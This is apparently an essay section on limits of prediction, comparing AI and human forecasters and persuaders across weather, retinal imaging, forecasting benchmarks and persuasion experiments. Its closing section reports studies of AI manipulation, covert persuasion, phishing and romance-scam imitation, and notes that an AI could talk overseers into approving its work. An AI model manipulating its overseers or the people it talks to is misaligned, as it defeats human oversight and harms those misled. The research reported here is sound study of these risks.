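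Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about using such models to study the limit. Machine-learning weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. In experiments with a simplified atmosphere, models given only the large, slow variables forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models given everything. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps is skilful for 9.3 days, but errors grow faster in the version with one-hour steps, which is skilful for only two. Leaving out small disturbances helps a model forecast large weather systems, but such a model can't show how much those disturbances limit prediction of the real atmosphere.

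But Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather rather than another run of the model. They suggest that small disturbances may have little effect on large weather systems. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reconciles their result with the two-week limit by applying the limit only to forecasts of the whole state of the atmosphere, since some large patterns change slowly enough to be predictable for longer. It also notes that only GraphCast has shown the effect so far. A later study with the same version of GraphCast, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), likewise restricts its findings to large-scale weather, because the model's grid is too coarse for anything smaller. It is still uncertain whether much better observations would extend the horizon beyond two weeks, but practical forecasts have not passed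 it.

### A signal in the retina

Photographs of the back of the eye provide the clearest example of a false limit. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) trained neural networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the networks identified which was which 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). They also estimated age to within 3.26 years on average. Doctors had not thought that such photographs contained this information, or at least not in a measurable form.

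The doctors had not been trying to identify a patient's sex from the retina, since they could tell without it, so their failure to see the signal was weak evidence that it did not exist. A weaker algorithm could also have misled researchers. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of only about 0.67 for sex when the researchers retrained just the last layers of an existing network. The two results come from separate studies, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

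The 2017 networks did much worse at predicting heart attacks and similar events, with an AUC of 0.70. A person's sex already affects the retina when the camera takes the picture, but a heart attack also depends on what happens afterwards. The networks may also have had fewer heart attacks to learn from, so 0.70 is not necessarily close to the limit.

### The results of research

People had more reason to look for patterns in research results, because scientists regularly have to guess which experiments will work. BrainBench tests this ability with pairs of summaries of recent neuroscience papers, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Human experts chose the version they thought was real, and a language model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that the models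 did better than the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. The models were also more often right when they were more confident.

So the experts had not reached the limit of prediction on this task, though choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result before anyone has run the experiment. An altered summary might also contain clues that have nothing to do with neuroscience. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on backwards text also excelled at BrainBench. They evidently relied on statistical patterns that can be found without reading as people do, which helps explain how experts could miss them.

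Experiments on AI research show that a powerful model's failure can also make predictable results seem unpredictable. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even when they could search for relevant papers. The researchers attribute this failure to how people had used the models, and they built a specialised system that they also tested on unpublished projects. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on such comparisons equalled or beat leading general models.

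Additional relevant information can improve predictions more than a better model can. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of experiments that had taken more than 171,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. When language models could draw on results from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between their ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose by 0.27. In a comparison of 13 models, access to these earlier results could improve the rankings more than switching to another model or letting the same model reason for longer.

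### What failure can prove

The limits that fell differ from those that held mainly in what determines the answer.

| Task | What determines the answer | Effect of better methods on the same inputs | Effect of better inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from a retinal photograph | Anatomy visible in the picture | No known signal before, AUC of 0.97 after | Not needed |
| Success of AI research ideas | Largely the idea and the test | Specialised training helps | Past experiments help more than a new model |
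| Births within three years | Plans, biology and later events | Leading methods score about the same | Asking about plans helps greatly |
| Grades at 15 | Six more years of life | Little gain over a simple formula | Probably many small gains |
| Retweets | Appeal, audience and early luck | Modest gains | Seeing the early spread helps greatly |
| Weather after two weeks | Small differences in today's state | No practical forecast so far | Possibly large gains |

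Better methods made the most difference where the answer was already in the data but people could not see it. Where the answer also depends on later events, new methods have added little, and the large gains have come from new information. In both situations, having too few cases can hide a signal. But the Dutch registers show that even millions of cases are not enough if the data don't cover the right question.

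The number of teams that failed to find a signal matters less than how much their methods differed. Suppose a dataset has a 50% chance of containing an undiscovered signal, and each team would have a 20% chance of finding it if it existed. If 160 teams had independent chances, their failure would make a signal practically impossible, because the chance of them all missing it would be 0.8¹⁶⁰. If their methods were so similar that they would all succeed or fail together, their failure would reduce the probability of a signal only from 50% to 44%. The Fragile Families teams were somewhere between these two cases.

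A failed search for a way to predict something is better evidence of irreducible error when a known source of chance would explain the failure, as it would for conception and the spread of links. Even then, the evidence applies only to a particular set of inputs. Doctors had not searched seriously for signs of sex in the retina, and no known source of chance explained their failure to see them. Forecasting elections and wars is more like predicting births than like reading retinal photographs, because later events help determine the answer. Failure to predict them is therefore better evidence of irreducible error, but forecasters may still be overlooking a clue that was available at the time.

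## Are the best human forecasters near the limit?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people at predicting elections, wars and economic data, but nobody knows how far either group is from the limit. Forecasting is a convenient test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. But each event happens only once, so its true probability can't be observed, and researchers have to infer the limit from forecasters' scores.

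### What a Brier score contains

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into parts. First group the forecasts by their stated probability, so that all the 80% forecasts are together, and likewise all the 20% forecasts. The score is then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and o, the share of all events that happened, so it is high if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Outcome uncertainty is o(1 − o), which depends only on the questions.

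Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions and uses only two probabilities.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 34 | 34% |

Both groups are off by ten percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.010. Resolution is 0.086 and outcome uncertainty is 0.224, which gives a Brier score of 0.148. The forecaster could lower the score by 0.010 by saying 70% and 10% instead. Any larger improvement has to come from resolution, for example by finding out which of the 40 "likely" events are really unlikely.

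Outcome uncertainty is easy to confuse with irreducible error, but it is only the score of someone who answers 34% every time. The irreducible error is outcome uncertainty minus the best resolution that the available information allows. It follows that

headroom = calibration error + (best possible resolution − actual resolution)

We can calculate every term in this formula from a track record except the best possible resolution. Superforecasters are well calibrated, so they have little to gain from adjusting their probabilities up or down. Their resolution might still be far below the best possible, but we can't tell from their scores alone.

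### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) developed the BIN model to explain why some forecasters are more accurate than others. In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity, the sum of everything that bears on the outcome, ends up above zero. Each forecaster receives an imperfect signal of that quantity. Information is the part of the signal that varies with the hidden quantity, noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons, and bias is a constant shift in one direction. They applied the model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, where training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters had all improved accuracy. Noise reduction contributed consistently to all three improvements.

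On questions that are even bets for anyone without information, an unbiased forecaster whose signal captures half of the variance of the hidden quantity scores 0.167 in this model. If the signal also contains noise with half the variance of its informative part, and the forecaster does not notice, the score rises to 0.205. Removing the noise lowers the score by 0.038, and after that only more information can help. For instance, a noise-free signal that captures 60% of the variance lowers the score to 0.148.

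Teams of people can already average out much of their noise, and AI developers do the same cheaply by running a model several times. A large and lasting AI lead over a good human team would therefore probably have to come from using more information. The BIN model can show whether one group uses more information than another, but not how much a perfect forecaster could use. Outcomes depend partly on chance events that have not happened yet, which no forecaster can predict.

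*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. That is far more often than luck would explain if the two were equally accurate, so the analysts had some room to improve. But companies usually report higher earnings than analysts expect, so adding a cent to every estimate would also win most such comparisons. The system's advantage may have come from correcting this known bias, without extracting any new information.

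Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI has a real advantage in gathering information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Those results were public, so a person's error from not reading them is avoidable if the stated information includes everything published by that day. If it includes only what a person can read in the time available, the same error may be irreducible.

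### AI systems and superforecasters

The main comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the word "superforecaster". Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

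According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. The p-value for the difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often differ by as much through chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

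None of these values proves equality, because a test with too little data would also fail to find a difference. The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answered later ones. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after the adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings in the fall:

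| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Harford observes that both people and machines are much closer to guessing than to perfection. But forecasters cannot close the whole gap between 69 and 100, because a score of 100 would require knowing every outcome in advance.

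The index can also move when nobody's accuracy has changed. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, traces the fall to newer, harder questions added to the pool. The index depends on the average difficulty of the whole pool, and a harder pool also compresses the gaps between forecasters. The index could therefore level off or fall even while forecasters were improving.

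A newer human baseline should make the comparison more reliable. In July the Institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and in mid-October Harford wrote that the Institute was still gathering human forecasts.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform form one team, the ten best bots form another, and both teams answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot cannot make the team through luck on the shared ones.

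In spring 2026, the teams shared 99 questions on subjects from elections to car deliveries. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and they could not see what the professionals had predicted. For a yes/no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

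A score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave 49% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
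| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

As Metaculus reported at the time, the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was almost certainly real (p = 0.00001). By the summer of 2026, it had practically disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), which is like giving 60% instead of 59.8% to something that happens. The p-value implies the wide interval in the last row of the table, so either team could really have been several points ahead.

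Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Averaging therefore explains much of the bots' team result, but it helps only up to a point. Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.51 in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding a weak bot may remove some noise, but it also dilutes the better bots' information.

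AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. On August 20, with the summer Cup still in progress, a bot was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than head-to-head tests. The fall Cup does not end until January 1, 2027.

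### Copied prices and looked-up data

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and some language models repeat it. The main example in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* is GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. A model can score well by copying the price even if it has no forecasting skill of its own.

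Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in people forecasting better than AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself discovered the copying, and anyone can check its effect in the published data. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that they typically get an index of 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

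Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, the two strongest cases for beating the market were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Other people had already singled out these two, so testing them separately is reasonable. The superforecasters, who had seen only an older price, had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market on the day the forecasts were due.

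If many systems copy the market, their accuracy will level off at the market's, which could look like the limit of prediction even when better forecasts are possible. And if Cassi's system and the superforecasters really did beat the market price, the market was not at that limit.

Another objection is that many of the questions reward looking up data. The Institute agrees that dataset questions may favour language models, which are good at collecting figures and working out how often something has happened before. On its preliminary leaderboard, which scores only these questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are of the same kind, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also criticises the design because the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update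 their forecasts, although Good Judgment's own research shows that teams do better. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters warn that this design makes an early AI "win" more likely.

These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench measures people at their best. They apply much less to FutureEval, where the professionals are current, work as a team and answer the same questions as the bots. The professionals' lead has nearly vanished there too. In spring the bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions and trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions. This fits the idea that data-heavy questions suit bots, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. FutureEval's questions are also short-term, and every event in the spring tournament was decided within about five months.

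Good Judgment's best example of human skill is forecasting the US central bank's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted these decisions about as well as the market, but relied heavily on market data. A week before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s, and the bank did cut rates. But answering 100% instead of 92% improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is above 96%, and one success can't show that it was. Good Judgment says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence.

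### How much markets improve on simple rules

Daniel Reeves's argument that the best forecasters are near the limit goes back to *Prediction Without Markets*, his 2010 study with Goel, Watts and Pennock. They compared prediction markets with simple statistical models for sports results and film revenues. The American football model used only home advantage and the teams' recent records, and the film model used the number of screens and search traffic. The markets' typical error (root mean squared error) was only about 3% lower than the models' for sports and 6% lower for films. Their mean squared error, which is what the Brier score measures, was about 6% and 12% lower.

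Many well-informed people betting money add little to a crude formula. This may be because most of the remaining error is chance, or because the bettors and the formula missed the same things, as the Fragile Families teams may have.

Alexander replied in August 2026 with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, arguing that the same improvement looks large when compared with a different baseline. Adding the teams' records to a model that used only home advantage reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points. The market reduced it by another 0.4, half the improvement that came from knowing how good the two teams were. He also argues that sport is unusually unpredictable, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

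Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of their data. The typical error in predicting the margin was 15.1 points using home advantage alone, 13.5 for the model with team records and 13.0 for the best market. The market's error was still less than 4% smaller than the model's. This weakens the idea that evenly matched teams explain the whole result, though even mismatched football games may be harder to predict than politics.

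Alexander's stronger evidence comes from Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics. Professional forecasters there beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale. In the sports data, the markets beat that baseline by only 0.04. Forecasters have therefore already gone well past the limit that the sports results would suggest for geopolitics.

Part of the 0.13 takes little skill to achieve. About two thirds of the yes/no questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved "no", and on such a mix a forecaster who always said 33% would gain 0.03. More importantly, the 0.13 measures how much forecasters have achieved, not how much they could still improve. People can do far better than a crude rule either because they have found nearly all the clues in a domain or because the domain has so many clues that finding half is enough.

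Markets have grown enormously since 2010, so Alexander asked an AI model to repeat the sports comparison with current betting data. The model's answer was almost the same as the earlier result. If that is right, 16 years of extra money and talent brought sports markets no closer to certainty, which would be good evidence of a limit on how accurately sport can be forecast. Alexander could not follow the model's reasoning and does not vouch for it.

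### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then estimates the ceiling for geopolitical forecasting with three "anchors". Each takes a past case of something improving on its predecessor and assumes that future AI will improve on the best people by as much. On his scale, which is based on Metaculus results, always guessing 50% scores about −20, an average person 0, the best AI forecasters of August 2026 about 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50.

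The first anchor, the markets' improvement over simple models in the 2010 study, gives a ceiling of 56. The second, Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals, gives a ceiling of 65.

The last anchor, from chess, gives 85. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a human champion could still have won if the computer had started one pawn down. Computers can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, since the number may still be rising, and equates three pawns with about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that the limit is above the best forecasters by three times Samotsvety's lead over professionals.

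All three results depend heavily on how good Samotsvety is. Alexander took the figure of 50 from the team's own account of its record, which he calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. The table shows each ceiling calculated from both figures. The calculation for the first anchor applies the 6% improvement found for films and treats points on the scale as proportional to squared error, which is only roughly true.

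| Assumed improvement on the best human team | Alexander's ceiling | If the team scores 40 | If the team scores 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 47 | 56 |
| As much as the team's lead over professionals | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| Three times that lead | 85 | 55 | 95 |

A ten-point uncertainty about one human team moves the chess ceiling by 40 points, because the anchor counts the team's lead three times. With the lower figure, all three ceilings are between 45 and 55, only five to 15 points above the best human forecasters.

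A deeper problem with the chess analogy is that chess has no irreducible error. A position contains everything needed to find the best move, and people fall short only because they cannot calculate far enough. In geopolitics, part of the error comes from events that nobody can foresee. A forecaster with unlimited ability to calculate might surpass people at using the available information by as much as a chess computer does, and still be only a little more accurate.

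Handicaps also don't measure how close a player is to perfection. A computer that starts two pawns down wins because its human opponent makes mistakes it can exploit. Forecasters competing on Brier scores have no opponent to exploit, because they are scored only against events. Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times, whereas forecasters have to wait for events to happen. He correctly replied that this affects how hard it is to build a better forecaster, not where the limit is.

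Alexander also estimates that if a market run by today's best forecasters stood at 50% and the event happened, an AI at his ceiling would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor. He finds such gains exciting but admits that they may sound disappointing.

These ceilings are larger than they sound, because an average over events that happened understates how far individual forecasts move. If a forecaster could sort the market's 50% questions into equal groups with true probabilities of 64% and 36%, their average forecast for the events that happened would be 0.64² + 0.36² = 54%. So even the lowest ceiling would mean moving a typical forecast by 14 points. The highest would mean moving it by 24 or 25 points and would cut the Brier score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.19.

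The anchors illustrate some plausible amounts of progress, but none measures the limit itself. Alexander describes his calculations as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI. He gives about 70% odds that AI will end up far beyond the best people. He also suspects that the ceiling varies greatly between questions. Someone who understands AI and economics deeply might predict whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. But no amount of understanding would let anyone reliably predict the winner of a game between two equal teams.

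### Parity and plateaus

An AI system that keeps improving will reach the human level whether or not that level is near a limit. Chess computers matched the world champion in the late 1990s and kept improving for decades. Parity with the best human forecasters would suggest a limit only if there were some reason for AI to stop improving at that point.

Disagreement between two forecasters with equal scores can show that both have room to improve. If they give an event probabilities a and b, the squared error of their average is the average of their squared errors minus (a − b)²/4. Suppose a human team and an AI team have the same Brier score, but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would lower the score by 0.01, so each team had at least that much room to improve. If both teams had the same information and had reached the limit, their forecasts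 would never differ, because each would always state the true probability.

In spring, the FutureEval professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams' averages were nearly equal. Because their forecasts differed, at least one team had room to improve, and probably both did.

AI might also stall at the human level for reasons unrelated to irreducible error, such as copying markets that people run. People and AI can also make the same mistakes. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and by November it had solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction are bias, which a better forecaster could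 avoid.

How AI compares with human forecasters depends on the kind of question. Alexander reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these. De Neufville lists more mundane weaknesses, such as being unable to open some web pages, and takes these as a sign that AI has not reached its ceiling even on ordinary questions.

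If forecasting had reached a real plateau, new models would keep improving at other tasks while their forecasting scores stayed level on fresh questions of similar difficulty. Systems built in different ways would converge on the same probabilities, and averaging their forecasts with one another's or with people's would not improve accuracy further. Their shared level of accuracy would also have to be higher than that of the market prices they could see.

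The FutureEval scores are not yet enough to tell whether the bot team's progress has stopped or only paused. The team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one point by the summer. A ceiling at the human level would produce this pattern, but so could continued progress, because the margin of error in a single season is several times larger than the one-point gain.

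## Can AI persuade people better than people can?

In text conversations, AI now changes people's opinions more than champion debaters do, but nobody has tested whether it is also better at persuading people to do themselves serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have no meaningful lead over people in forecasting or in persuading people to act against their own interest. Persuasion affects oversight more directly than forecasting does, because an overseer can't act as a check on an AI system that can talk them into approving its work.

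### What a persuasion ceiling would be

A ceiling on persuasion would be the largest change in a listener's beliefs or actions that any possible message could cause under stated conditions, such as ten minutes of text chat. The change is relative to what the listener would have believed or done without the message. Nobody has tried most possible messages, and no accepted estimate of the ceiling exists. The ceiling differs from Bayes error, which limits how well a judge can predict an answer.

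If 30% of people would sign a petition anyway, no persuader can add more than 70 percentage points, which is a loose upper limit on the maximum possible effect. Experiments can give a lower limit. If the best human persuaders add 20 points and an AI system adds 25, the maximum is at least 25, and the human persuaders were at least five points below it. If the two tied, the maximum could still be far above both results.

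### What makes AI more persuasive

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). But results varied widely between studies, and the model, the topic and the design of the conversation together explained about 82% of that variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive the best AI can be.

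*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early test in which 820 participants held live debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between people. For example, if half of the participants moved towards a human opponent, about 65% would move towards GPT-4. Without the personal information, the odds were only 21% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

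Personalisation mattered much less in a far larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

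| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The researchers estimate that the best combination of these methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They mention theories that people have hard psychological limits to how far they can be persuaded, but leave open whether the upper limit is higher than 15.9 points. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power increased the shift by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The developers' own versions showed no reliable trend, perhaps because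 the companies trained them so differently.

### AI against champion debaters

Those experiments had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited some of the strongest they could find for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the best. They also brought in professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

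| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. This improved their results by only about one point, which may have been chance. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. The human results therefore reflected the limits of these people under these conditions, but a researcher who had seen only those results might have concluded that persuasion itself was limited to about ten points.

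AI's lead came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, margin of error about 1.7). These limits also cut the number of checkable claims AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' belief that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with how many of the partner's claims were false.

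These results refute the broad claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least for opinions and text chat. They count less against the narrower claim that AI makes no better use of the same number of words. Speed seems to have been decisive in written persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it is irrelevant in most areas. However, their forecast allows people simple automated tools, and the experiment did not. It disabled copying and pasting, so debaters could not use a library of prepared answers, which might have closed some of the gap. The experiment also did not test speech, where a machine can't deliver 300 words in a second.

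### Acts against the listener's own interest

The opinion studies do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's restricted prediction, and neither do studies of small gifts to charity, because people often make such gifts voluntarily. A proper test would need to compare AI with trained human persuaders at getting listeners to do something with a real downside for them.

Four experiments come closer to this than the opinion studies do:

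- Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz. Most had a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human partners earned more if they succeeded.
- *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a test of fraudulent emails on 101 people.
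- Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the early stages of a romance scam. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI.
- In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus, and AI or professional canvassers asked them to donate it to Save the Children.

| Act | Human persuaders | Control | After human persuasion | After AI persuasion |
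|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a wrong quiz answer | Paid online workers | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Clicking a phishing link | Experts | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Complying with a chat partner's requests | Human operators | None | 18% | 46% |
| Donating from a £1 bonus | Professional canvassers | Baseline | 7p more | 21p more |

The quiz fits the restriction best, because each wrong answer cost the quiz taker money, and Claude did about twice as much damage as the human persuaders. But the stakes were small and the human persuaders were untrained. Claude's lead also shrank as quiz takers gained experience, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by roughly one point with each question. After Claude had argued for an answer that quiz takers were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

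The other three are weaker tests. If the four groups in the phishing study were about equal in size, a real difference of 25 points between AI and the experts could have gone undetected. The difference in the romance study amounts to about six people, and the study ended before the stage when scammers take their victims' money. The donation experiment was large, and AI clearly beat experienced professionals, but giving up to £1 to a children's charity is the kind of act that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude.

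Several other studies measured what people did but had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI persuades better than people do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when an AI system steered them towards one, compared with 22% when the books only had sponsored placement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in three countries. People were more willing to stake a bonus on an investment after talking with it than after reading static information cards. When told to manipulate, it also reversed more people's preferences between two health supplements, but it did not significantly change how many would give up money for a trial. The investment was not clearly against anyone's interest, because participants believed it might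 double their bonus.

Persuasion seems to become harder when it asks for a sacrifice. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played group games in which they could contribute to a common goal. AI assistants that encouraged contributions succeeded only for the first few rounds, while those that made excuses for selfishness had larger and more lasting effects. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but mostly among those who already supported the cause. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so AI's advantage over people in changing opinions may not extend to acts that require a sacrifice.

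The restricted prediction can therefore mean two things. If it covers people who act against their interest because someone has misled them, the quiz is evidence against it, though not yet with trained persuaders. If it covers only people who knowingly make a serious sacrifice, the evidence is missing and will stay scarce because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to participants. The first meaning matters more for oversight, because an overseer who approves a dangerous system will probably believe it is safe.

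### Persuasion outside paid experiments

AI has much less influence when people haven't agreed to hear its arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

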